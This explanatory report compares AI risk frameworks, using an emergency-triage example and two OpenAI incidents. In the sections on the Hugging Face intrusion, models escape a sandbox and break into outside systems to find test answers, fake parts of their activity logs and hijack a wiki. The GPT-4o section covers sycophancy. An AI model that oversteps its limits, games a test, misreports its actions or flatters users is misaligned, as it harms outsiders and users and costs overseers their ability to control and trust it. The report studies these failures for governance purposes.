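Suppose the triage firm replaces its general-purpose model with a small one that it trains only to rank emergency patients. In its plan, the firm proposes to retrain this model twice a year on recent hospital records. The protocol requires a test on 2,000 critical patients from hospitals that supplied no training data. The firm may release a new version only if it ranks at most 5% of the critical patients too low and does no worse than the current version on the 300 children among them. The firm explains in its impact assessment that it tests children separately because retraining could improve average performance while harming smaller groups.

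The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. For every change in the plan, it must find either that there is reasonable assurance the device will stay safe and effective or that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The FDA can therefore reject the 5% limit before the firm has retrained anything. Under the NIST framework, the ISO/IEC standards and Article 9 of the EU AI Act, the organisation sets this kind of limit itself, and an outsider may review it later or not at all.

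Six months after approval, the firm tests its first retrained version. It ranks 70 of the 2,000 patients too low (3.5%), compared with 100 (5%) for the current version. But among the 300 children, the errors have risen from 15 (5%) to 24 (8%). The firm can't release this version under the plan, although it would help patients on average. If the firm released it anyway, the FDA would generally regard the device as adulterated and misbranded, and could seize it or go to court.

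The firm adds more children's records, as its protocol allows, and retrains the model. It must then test it on new patients, because it used the results from the old ones to decide what to fix. This time the model meets both limits. The firm documents the change, updates the device's labelling, tells the hospitals what is different and releases the update without a new application.

The plan allows only changes within the device's intended use, according to the trade publication Healthcare Dive, so the firm could not use it to offer the assistant to patients at home. It also covers only changes to the device. If nurses' catch rate fell from 90% to 60% without any modification, the plan would not require a test, and the hospital or the firm would have to discover the problem another way.

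### Why a general-purpose model is hard to fit in

US law defines a medical device largely by its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. A general-purpose model sold for writing, programming and other tasks has no single intended use for its developer to state in an application. The model will therefore usually not be a device, even if a triage product depends on it entirely. The firm that builds the triage product is the manufacturer and has to satisfy the FDA.

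That firm would struggle to write a change control plan. The FDA wants specific, planned modifications, but the model's developer decides what changes and may not tell its customers much in advance. A plan to "install whatever the developer releases next" would probably be too vague, even if it included a good test. The firm could instead keep using one fixed version of the model for as long as the developer offers it.

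The developer would also find it hard to submit a plan for the model itself. Test data should represent the patients and settings a device is intended for, and a limit of 5% missed emergencies does not apply when the same model translates contracts. The developer would need a separate set of tests for each medical use, including uses it doesn't know about. Someone at home with chest pain can still ask the general-purpose chatbot for advice, even if its developer didn't intend that use.

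### The UK's sector regulators

In a 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, the UK government adopted a general policy of regulating AI according to its use. Existing regulators apply five principles in their own fields: safety and security, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to challenge decisions. The principles are not themselves law, so regulators rely on their existing powers. The medicines and medical devices regulator would deal with the triage assistant, and the financial conduct regulator with the bank's lending. The EU also applies existing product laws to AI in medical devices and lifts, alongside the AI Act.

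Labour came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. A parliamentary committee was still calling for an AI bill in September 2026. The AI Security Institute, called the AI Safety Institute until 2025, tests frontier models but is not a regulator and cannot stop a release.

In a speech on 30 November 2026, the British Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. The Prime Minister's Office published the speech as *We need to draw a line in the sand*. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI.

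He indicated that international principles should come before a British bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. The sector approach therefore stays in place for now. But a tipping point in AI self-improvement would happen inside an AI company, where the medical device and financial regulators have little to inspect. The government seems to accept that somebody should oversee the models themselves.

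### Whether regulating by use is enough

Supporters of relying on sector regulators argue that these regulators already know their industries. A device reviewer can find out how many emergencies nurses miss unaided, and a bank examiner knows what default rate is normal. A general AI regulator would have to learn such things for every industry. Sector laws also apply regardless of the technology. Refusing a loan because of someone's ethnicity is unlawful whether a clerk or a neural network makes the decision, so a new AI law might add paperwork without protecting people any better.

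The organisation that chooses how a model is used can often prevent harm more easily than the developer can. For example, a hospital can make nurses rank a patient before they see the assistant's answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is not a property of the model supports this. A health regulator is much more likely to protect patients like the 16 who were missed than any of the frontier safety frameworks, which do not cover them.

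One objection to relying on sector rules is that no sector regulator is responsible for the underlying model. A bank examiner can ask how the bank validated a model it bought, but the banking agencies acknowledge in SR 26-2 that vendors may withhold the code, data and methodology. The bank can test the model's answers, but this may not expose a model that behaves well only during tests.

Dividing oversight by sector can also hide a common cause. Suppose an update to one widely used model leads to 24 serious errors in a year, spread evenly across the fields of eight regulators. Each regulator sees three errors and might reasonably blame them on careless customers. Someone has to count the errors across sectors and have the authority to make the developer fix the model. Some harms also involve no regulated user, as when an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face.

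Sector regulators are responding to the danger from frontier models through the firms they supervise. Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes (2026), in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, report that US regulators are asking banks whether they can control increasingly autonomous systems, and that the Bank of England is pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. Quick recovery from an AI-driven attack limits the damage to a bank's customers, but it doesn't prevent the same model from being used against another target.

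Use-based regulation could extend further up the supply chain. UK financial regulators can already oversee outside suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical, which could in principle include an AI developer. But that power exists to protect the financial system, so it would not help with a flaw that harmed only patients. A regulator in charge of a use also may not cover every technology put to that use. The US banking agencies had supervised bank models for decades, but they left generative AI out of their guidance, SR 26-2.

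## Two incidents, one before release and one after

In July 2026, an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability led them to break into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Hugging Face had no part in the test, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage. Fifteen months earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It withdrew the update within days.

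### The intrusion into Hugging Face

To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had turned off safeguards that its public products use and relied on a sandbox to keep the models off the internet. The models escaped the sandbox and searched Hugging Face's systems for the answers to the test. The dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

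| 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices unauthorised messages and internet access during training |
| 4–5 July | The models' activity causes an outage at OpenAI, which closes some routes and later resumes testing |
| 10–13 July | Models break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose models were responsible |
| 19–20 July | A security alert prompts OpenAI to investigate, and it connects its models to the intrusion |
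| 21 July | OpenAI publicly confirms its role |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report |

Hugging Face found that the intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, but found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its platform. The models also took control of part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that about 700 agents, or running copies of the models, joined the attack. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by 1 October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have accessed their systems.

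OpenAI (2026) said in its July statement that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The August account shows that the decisive alert came three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the intrusion. Hugging Face's own monitoring, which uses AI to sort security warnings, had already caught it.

Hugging Face then tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The company used an open model on its own computers instead. The blocked requests support Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that a model often can't determine from a request alone whether helping would be harmful.

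Hugging Face closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected systems, replaced credentials and reported the intrusion to the police. OpenAI shut down the internal model and restricted access to it. It also began requiring automated monitoring of the models' written reasoning in all training and tests where models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

### Whether the test was deployment

OpenAI's staff were testing the internal model rather than relying on it for work, so OpenAI had not deployed it in the ordinary sense. A company that uses an unreleased model to write its code has a much weaker claim to be only testing it. But *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes OpenAI as having deployed these systems with fewer restrictions than its public ones, and says real harm resulted.

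Outsiders need protection before a model's release. But if every test counted as a deployment, a company that had to prove its safeguards adequate before any deployment could not run the tests that would provide the proof. It makes more sense to base some duties on what a model can reach. Rules could require a company to contain and monitor any powerful model that might affect outside systems, while duties such as giving customers instructions would begin at release.

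The intrusion wasn't purely a research incident either. GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part, was already publicly available, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing* (2026). Its copies reproduced one of the attacks and put some of Hugging Face's private test data in a public dataset. OpenAI was therefore testing a released model in a system it had not released. Rules for models might cover that test even if rules for products do not.

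EU law leaves the question open. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act's reporting rules probably don't apply, because the model was unreleased and the Act exempts testing before release. But the Commission told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that duties for advanced models last from the start of the main training run until retirement. According to Faisal's summary of a Bloomberg report, Commission officials also think the research exemption no longer covers a test once it affects people outside the laboratory. This seems sensible for an incident that has already happened, but before starting a test, a company needs to know which precautions the law requires.

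### Who had to be told about the intrusion

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the intrusion from a company's blog post (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If the EU Code's five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applied and ran from 20 July, when OpenAI made the connection, a report was due by 25 July. The blog post appeared well before then. Benifei's complaint is still reasonable, because a regulator can require details that a company could leave out of a blog post.

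Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services told lawmakers in August that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, Mission Local reports. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of the law's four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm of a kind that did not occur here. Only the fourth, which covers models that deceive their developer, could have applied.

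SB 53's exclusion covers only tests designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* overstates the exclusion by saying it covers this kind of test. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR later found that some had faked parts of their activity logs, according to Mission Local, which strengthens the case for deception. The remaining dispute is whether the deception showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI called the intrusion a "warning shot" about loss of control, but nobody was hurt and the financial damage appears to have been limited.

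SB 53's periodic summaries of risk from internal use would come too late to alert the state to an ongoing attack. OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen the law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

An incident without obvious damage is even harder to fit into reporting rules. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts to one another. Outside researchers found them. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, OpenAI had treated this as misalignment, whereas it followed its security procedures in the Hugging Face case. OpenAI eventually filed an EU report on the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that no deadline clearly applies when a model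 does something nobody intended and causes no measurable harm.

### Whether OpenAI should have foreseen it

Most AI safety researchers would call the Hugging Face intrusion a safety failure, because the models escaped their developer's control and did something harmful that it didn't intend. Under Lin and colleagues' distinction, the label depends on whose intentions count. Hugging Face was attacked, which is a security matter, but no person had decided to attack it.

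The general danger was foreseeable. Fortune's *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) notes that researchers had warned of such incidents for years. KQED describes an earlier test in which a researcher asked a version of Anthropic's Mythos to escape from an isolated system, and the model went further than asked. The EU Code also required OpenAI to assess loss of control and cyber offence, and to consider AI models as possible insider threats.

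Other frameworks would have helped less. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, designers should consider intended use and foreseeable human misuse, but this incident was neither. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development only for models that reach its Critical threshold. OpenAI tests a model partly to find out whether it has reached that threshold, so it may run the test before it knows that the safeguards are needed.

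The test itself also gave the models a reason to cheat. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the intrusion. Many agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that the grader would also check how they had found it, so they kept attacking Hugging Face for no gain in score. Guide 51's order of preference would favour changing the test before adding guards, for instance by rewarding a model for reporting that a task seems impossible. OpenAI now trains its models to stop safely in such cases.

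### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that tried to please users by validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and encouraging impulsive actions. Researchers call this sycophancy. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports one example, in which a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger and ChatGPT supplied them.

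The update had generally scored well on OpenAI's usual fixed sets of test questions, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off but didn't specifically identify sycophancy. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

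The training was probably part of the cause. OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this helped weaken another reward that had limited sycophancy. People often like being agreed with, so a trial that measured whether they liked the model was a poor way to detect the problem.

A small trial can also miss rare but serious replies. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. Suppose that one user in 100 discusses a personal crisis in a given week, and one in 1,000 of those gets a dangerous reply:

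500,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 5,000

In a week-long trial with 50,000 users, the expected number of dangerous replies would be 0.5, and there would be about a 61% chance of seeing none. These rates are invented, but they show why an update can look safe in a trial and still harm many people after release.

### Sycophancy as a safety problem

The GPT-4o update was a safety failure under Amodei and colleagues' 2016 definition, because bad design led to unintended and potentially harmful behaviour. It would not count as one under a definition limited to catastrophes. The two incidents have a similar cause, however. In both, OpenAI rewarded a proxy for what it wanted, and the models achieved the proxy at the expense of the goal. It rewarded approval when it wanted helpful answers, and correct answers when it wanted to measure hacking skill.

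Few frameworks would have required OpenAI to foresee the problem. The Preparedness Framework did not track it, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. NIST's generative AI profile listed over-reliance on AI as a risk, but the profile was voluntary. None of the frameworks described here required OpenAI to report the update to a regulator in April 2025. A similar update today would probably trigger an EU report only if someone could link it to serious harm, which is difficult when the harm is a bad decision that a user might have made anyway.

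OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when test scores look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and let some users try new versions early. It had previously used "safety" in release decisions mainly for dangers such as malicious users, so the change extended its safety process to an everyday failure. It shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after poor alignment results, which is consistent with that promise, although the danger was different.

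### What monitoring caught

Users noticed the sycophancy within days because they could see it in their own conversations. OpenAI could respond quickly because it runs ChatGPT itself. It first changed the instructions given to the model, then restored the earlier version. A developer cannot withdraw every copy of a model that people have downloaded.

By contrast, about eight weeks passed between the first signs of trouble in OpenAI's research systems and the alert on 19 July. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know the significance of what another team had seen in May. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the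 incident.

Küsters doubts that such monitoring would work well across millions of runs. For example, suppose 100 runs in a million are dangerous, and a monitor flags 95% of those and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would produce 95 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one alert in ten would be real. Staff could still check every alert, but only if the company gave them enough time and the authority to stop a test.

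Outsiders know least about how OpenAI handled the early signs. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigated the models' behaviour, but OpenAI limited them to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. Mission Local reports that they also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. Their report is therefore better evidence about the models than about the company's management.

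### The limits of a single case

The Hugging Face intrusion shows that models can escape from a test and harm outsiders, but not how often. Anthropic's review of its own tests gives a rough idea. According to Faisal, the review found three cases of unauthorised access in 141,006 runs, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, a company running a million runs a year would expect about 21 cases. But Anthropic's models had internet access because of a misunderstanding with a testing partner, so the rate could be very different elsewhere.

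The intrusion also does not show how a public product would behave. When OpenAI later repeated the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and surrounding software, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. This is good evidence that safeguards outside the model matter, though the remaining risk depends on the original rate and how many copies are running.

The GPT-4o update is weak evidence about how many people sycophancy harms. The user who described having an eating disorder was pretending, and someone who received bad advice might never have connected it with an update that lasted only a few days. The quick withdrawal is also weak evidence that milder sycophancy would be caught, because users might enjoy it and never report it.

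## What the frameworks share and where they differ

Neither OpenAI incident fell neatly under one framework, because the frameworks are used to assess different things and cover different harms. They also differ in who decides how much risk is acceptable.

| Framework | What it judges | Harms that count | Who sets the acceptable level of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | An AI system in its setting | Injury, unfairness, loss of privacy and others | The organisation |
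| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | Harm to the organisation, individuals and society | The organisation |
| EU high-risk rules | A system for a listed use or product | Harm to health, safety or fundamental rights | The provider, though an authority can challenge it |
| EU rules for the most capable models | A model | Large-scale harm, including four named risks | The developer, though the AI Office can challenge it |
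| AI companies' own frameworks | A model and its safeguards | A few extreme dangers | The company's leaders |
| California and New York laws | Whether a developer keeps to its own framework | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | The developer |
| China's chatbot standard | A model's answers and the service built on it | 31 risks, from separatism to grossly inaccurate medical answers | The state |
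| US guidance on bank models | A bank's model and how the bank uses it | Mainly losses and poor decisions at the bank | The bank |
| US medical-device rules | A device, including planned updates | Harm to patients | The FDA, which approves or rejects the manufacturer's limits |

The next table covers evidence, responsibility and legal force.

| Framework | Evidence required | Who answers for it | Does it reach into research? | Is it binding? |
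|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | Tests and records that the organisation chooses | The organisation's executives | If the organisation applies it there | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Records that an auditor samples | Top management | If the certified scope includes it | No |
| EU high-risk rules | Tests against thresholds set in advance | Mainly the provider | Only trials in real-world conditions | Yes, from December 2027 |
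| EU rules for the most capable models | Evaluations of dangerous abilities, with a safety margin | The developer | Under the Code, yes; under the Act, lawyers disagree | The Act is, the Code is not |
| AI companies' own frameworks | Capability tests and an argument that safeguards are good enough | The company's leaders | Yes, at some thresholds | Not by themselves |
| California and New York laws | A published framework and summaries of risk assessments | The developer | Internal use of models | Yes, in New York from January 2027 |
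| China's chatbot standard | At least 90% acceptable answers to test questions | The provider | No | Formally no, but it supports compulsory registration |
| US guidance on bank models | Validation, and a comparison of predictions with results | The bank | Only the bank's own model-building | No, but examiners can act on unsafe practices |
| US medical-device rules | Tests on representative patients before sale | The manufacturer | The testing of planned updates | Yes |

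South Korea's law resembles the EU's two sets of rules, with much smaller fines. The Japanese and Singaporean guidance is voluntary, like NIST's.

Most of these frameworks use the same risk management cycle. *LITMUS* (2026), a paper on matching risks to uses of AI, describes "two largely parallel tracks", one inherited from general risk management and the other from technical AI safety research. The two tracks' procedures have moved closer together than that description suggests. Google DeepMind, for instance, follows steps in much the same order as ISO 31000, although its tests come from safety research.

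The frameworks differ more sharply over who decides how much risk is acceptable. In seven of the nine rows, the organisation that benefits from using or selling the AI makes the first decision, and often the only one. Only the Chinese state and the FDA set or approve a limit before release.

People also choose which harms a framework lists. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) object to treating risk as an objective property of models, because people decide what to name, measure and address. For example, a single patient's death matters to the FDA, while California's threshold is more than 50 people.

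### The triage assistant under each framework

In the invented emergency department, a software firm's assistant, built on a general-purpose model, ranks patients by urgency. Nurses used to catch 90% of its dangerous errors but now catch 60%, so the number of critical patients left ranked too low has risen from four a year to 16.

| | Model developer | Software firm | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
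| EU rules, once the high-risk duties apply | Documents the model and gives the firm the information it needs; assesses systemic risks if the model is among the most capable | Manages risk under Article 9, tests the assistant, designs it for human oversight, monitors it and reports serious incidents | Follows the instructions, assigns trained staff, monitors use and keeps logs; assesses the effect on patients' rights if it provides a public service |
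| US medical-device rules | Usually has no duties, because a general-purpose model is not a device | Applies to the FDA as the manufacturer and keeps updates within any approved plan | Reports deaths and serious injuries that the device may have caused |
| NIST AI RMF, if they choose to use it | Documents what the model cannot do reliably | Tests the assistant in conditions like those of a real emergency department | Sets a risk tolerance, monitors the assistant and can switch it off |
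| ISO/IEC 42001, if they want a certificate | Assesses and treats the risks of building the model | Does the same for the assistant | Does the same for its own use, and audits itself |
| The developer's own framework | Tests for extreme dangers, such as help with biological weapons | Has no duties | Has no duties |

Only the hospital is likely to notice the change, because the developer can't see the nurses or patients, and the firm sees only that the number of corrections has fallen.

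The EU AI Act addresses this problem more directly than the other frameworks. Article 14 requires the firm to design the assistant so that staff can remain aware of automation bias. However, the trial of AI-trained physicians in Pakistan suggests that awareness may not be enough.

A hospital could measure the catch rate with a small reliance drill that gives nurses 20 wrongly ranked practice cases and treats 15 or fewer corrections as a warning. The drill will give a false warning about 4% of the time if nurses still catch 90% of errors, and a correct warning about 95% of the time if they catch only 60%. Nurses who know they are being watched will probably check more carefully than usual, so the hospital should mix the cases into ordinary training.

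None of the frameworks in the table specifically requires such a drill, but under the EU rules the firm could write one into its instructions for use, and the hospital would then have to carry it out. An ISO auditor could also object if the hospital had planned a drill and skipped it. Under the US device rules, the hospital would have nothing to report until it connected a patient's injury with the assistant, which is hard to do when the nurse also accepted the ranking.

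### What frontier tests and hospital tests miss

A model could pass every test in its developer's safety framework and still be a poor choice for triaging patients. GovAI's *Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI* (2026) describes five practices that developers use against weapons and cyber misuse: filtering the training data, training the model further, monitoring its use, controlling access and evaluating it before deployment. A developer could do all five well without learning how often the model underestimates a patient's breathing problems.

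Models can even rank differently on the two kinds of test. A small model that knows little biology would easily pass a test for help with biological weapons, but the same ignorance could make it worse at recognising a rare emergency. Passing would be good evidence that the model can't help a terrorist much, but it wouldn't show whether the hospital's nurses could use it safely.

Even if the hospital tests the assistant on past arrivals, runs the drill every quarter, keeps the logs and passes its audit, it wouldn't discover that the underlying model can break into computer networks, because none of its patients' records contains a hacking task. The hospital also can use the model only through the firm's software and safeguards, whereas testers under the EU Code work with the least restricted version.

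A model doesn't have to be among the newest to be dangerous. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) cite a June 2026 demonstration at the University of Toronto, in which publicly available models running on local machines powered a computer worm that adapted as it spread. They want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and AI agents. If the triage firm had built its assistant on one of those models, the hospital would have seen only a list of patients, not which model produced it.

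The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* recommends that deployers assess the risks of their own uses of AI, but not systemic risks. That is sensible for a hospital, which has neither the access nor the expertise to test a model for hacking ability. But the hospital must then rely on the developer to assess systemic risks, or on a regulator that can inspect the developer's work.

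Some of the worst failures may also happen before a deployer is involved. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, argue that the summer's incidents arose in research and testing, so rules about release came too late. GPT-5.6 Sol was already public when it took part in the Hugging Face intrusion, so they overstate the point by saying the models had not been released. Their main argument still holds, because no customer's safeguards stood between OpenAI's test and Hugging Face. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, also wants safeguards for risky uses "behind closed doors".

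Better access would not solve the whole problem, even if a hospital could inspect everything the developer has. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control, and that training may only have taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

### Whether the frameworks reduce harm

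Some of the best data on how companies respond to AI risk come from what those companies publish. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and 100 more drawn at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. They collected 539 public documents, used a language model to find statements acknowledging any of 24 AI risks, and had people check the classifications.

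Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged no AI risk. An estimated 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95% confidence interval: 54% to 70%). Even in sectors that experts considered extremely vulnerable to a particular risk, most companies did not acknowledge that risk. Among companies that develop general-purpose models, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

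These figures measure disclosure, which is only loosely connected with safety. A company may manage a risk without publishing anything about it, or write about a risk and do nothing to manage it. The sample also leaves out several developers of the most capable models because they were not publicly listed. Still, if a company does not publicly acknowledge a risk, outsiders have little information about how it manages that risk.

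There is much less research on outcomes. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (2026) uses incidents from 2020 to 2026 in the public AI Incident Database to examine whether duties that apply after release work in practice. This approach can reveal failures to monitor or report, but the database does not record accidents that good monitoring prevented. It would probably also omit the hospital's 16 patients, because nobody had linked them to the assistant.

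*The Moral Check* (2026), a review of 130 works, makes the much stronger claim that there is a "near-zero correlation" between the paperwork organisations produce under frameworks such as NIST's and ISO/IEC 42001 and objective safety outcomes. Yet the review also finds an acute shortage of studies that test frameworks in advance or show that they reduce harm. Without such studies, it is hard to see how anyone could calculate the correlation reliably. The review supports the more modest conclusion that researchers have not shown a link between the paperwork and safety outcomes.

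Expert opinion is somewhat more favourable to safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts over several rounds about 24 AI risks. The experts estimated that if companies and governments carried on as usual, 18 of the risks each had more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If companies and governments adopted cost-effective safeguards, the experts put only five risks above 10%, though all 24 stayed above 5%. The lower estimates assume that the safeguards are carried out, and an organisation can adopt a framework without doing that.

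The most encouraging evidence for compulsory disclosure comes from outside AI. Saeri and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Downar and colleagues, which found that a British rule requiring listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports led them to cut emissions by about 8% relative to similar European companies. Compulsory disclosure can therefore change what companies do, at least when they have to report something measurable, but AI risks have no common unit as emissions do.

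None of these studies compares injuries at organisations that follow an AI framework with injuries at similar organisations that do not. They also do not measure whether ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, corporate safety frameworks or California's law have prevented any harm. Article 9 does not apply yet, so it has probably prevented little harm.

Researchers could run a trial in which, for example, ten randomly chosen hospitals start measuring nurses' catch rates now and ten others start a year later. If measuring cut the number of missed patients from 16 to four at each hospital, the first group would miss 40 in total and the second 160, a gap far too large to be due to chance. If it cut the number only from four to three, the totals would be 30 and 40. That gap could easily be due to chance, so the researchers would need many more hospitals. They can't test protection against catastrophes this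 way.

### What 2,206 proposed safeguards cover

Researchers have done more to catalogue safeguards than to test them. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* is a repository of 2,206 mitigations drawn from 47 frameworks. Its compilers screened more than 12,000 records and asked 104 experts to suggest other documents. They classified each mitigation by who should carry it out, when, and which risk it addresses. The repository records proposals, and its compilers warn that it does not show which mitigations organisations use or how well they work.

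In a smaller forerunner, *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations*, Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents. Testing and auditing accounted for 127 and general risk management for 125, compared with 50 for monitoring after deployment and 30 for responding to incidents. Another 19 concerned users' rights and redress, and only eight dealt with releasing a system in stages.

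The documents mostly addressed organisations that develop or deploy the most capable general-purpose systems. They contained less advice for regulators, purchasers, users and affected communities. The last three groups include the hospital, its nurses and its patients, who were closest to the 16 missed emergencies.

The counts need some caution because two documents, NIST's generative AI profile and a UK government paper on frontier AI, supplied 373 of the 831 mitigations (45%). A document that splits one recommendation into five also adds five to the total. The repository and its forerunner both leave out sector-specific guidance, where advice on nurses and triage would be most likely to appear.

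Laws and standards show a different pattern. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* used a language model to classify more than 1,000 governance documents, most of them American. Its *AI Lifecycle Stage* reports that these documents mention risks most often at two stages, deployment and then operation and monitoring. The initiative wants more attention to the earlier stage, when developers collect and process data. Lawmakers thus seem to worry most about systems in use, while the mitigation documents contain more on testing. The comparison is rough, because an organisation can also test a system after release.

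### Paperwork and enforcement

Critics say that frameworks mainly produce documents. *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) examines how the NIST framework would work for people in four roles at a consumer lender. It argues that a framework adds value only when it reaches people who have the responsibility, evidence and authority to correct a problem. At the hospital, a nurse might notice that colleagues no longer check the rankings, but only a director can have the screen redesigned. Meanwhile, the risk register still lists "nurse checks each ranking" as a safeguard, so its readers believe the checks are still happening.

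*The Perils of Agency* (2026), a study of people who build AI agents, found that immature assessment methods and a lack of reliable controls limited their ability to manage risk. Better forms would not help an organisation that lacks the means to reduce a risk. Duplicate paperwork is an easier problem to fix. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) combines the requirements of NIST, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act into eight areas, so a hospital could in principle use one test record for all three. No long-term field study has tested the scheme yet.

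Defenders of record-keeping reply that a regulator cannot enforce a duty without evidence. For example, two hospitals might have the same falling catch rate. The first planned a drill every quarter, and its file shows that nurses corrected only 12 of 20 wrong rankings in spring and that nobody acted. An auditor, a regulator or an injured patient's lawyer could use that record to show that the hospital knew. The second hospital wrote only that nurses check every ranking, so its file contains no such evidence.

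The reply is correct about the first hospital, but the hospital that measured the danger faces greater legal risk than the one that did not. A voluntary framework can therefore discourage hospitals from creating the records that would make enforcement possible. A law could remove that disadvantage by requiring every hospital to run the drill and keep the result.

Specific commitments have already exposed some failures, such as the testing deadline that Anthropic missed by three days. The source of a record matters too. In the Hugging Face intrusion, the agents faked parts of their activity logs, so an investigator who relied only on those logs could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

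*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) separates problems on which experts lack a scientific consensus from those where organisations fail to do what experts already agree on. The drop in the hospital's catch rate is largely a problem of failing to follow known practice, since 20 practice cases would probably reveal it. Experts lack a consensus on loss of control, so a regulator could make a developer keep every test result and still have no agreed score at which to stop a release.
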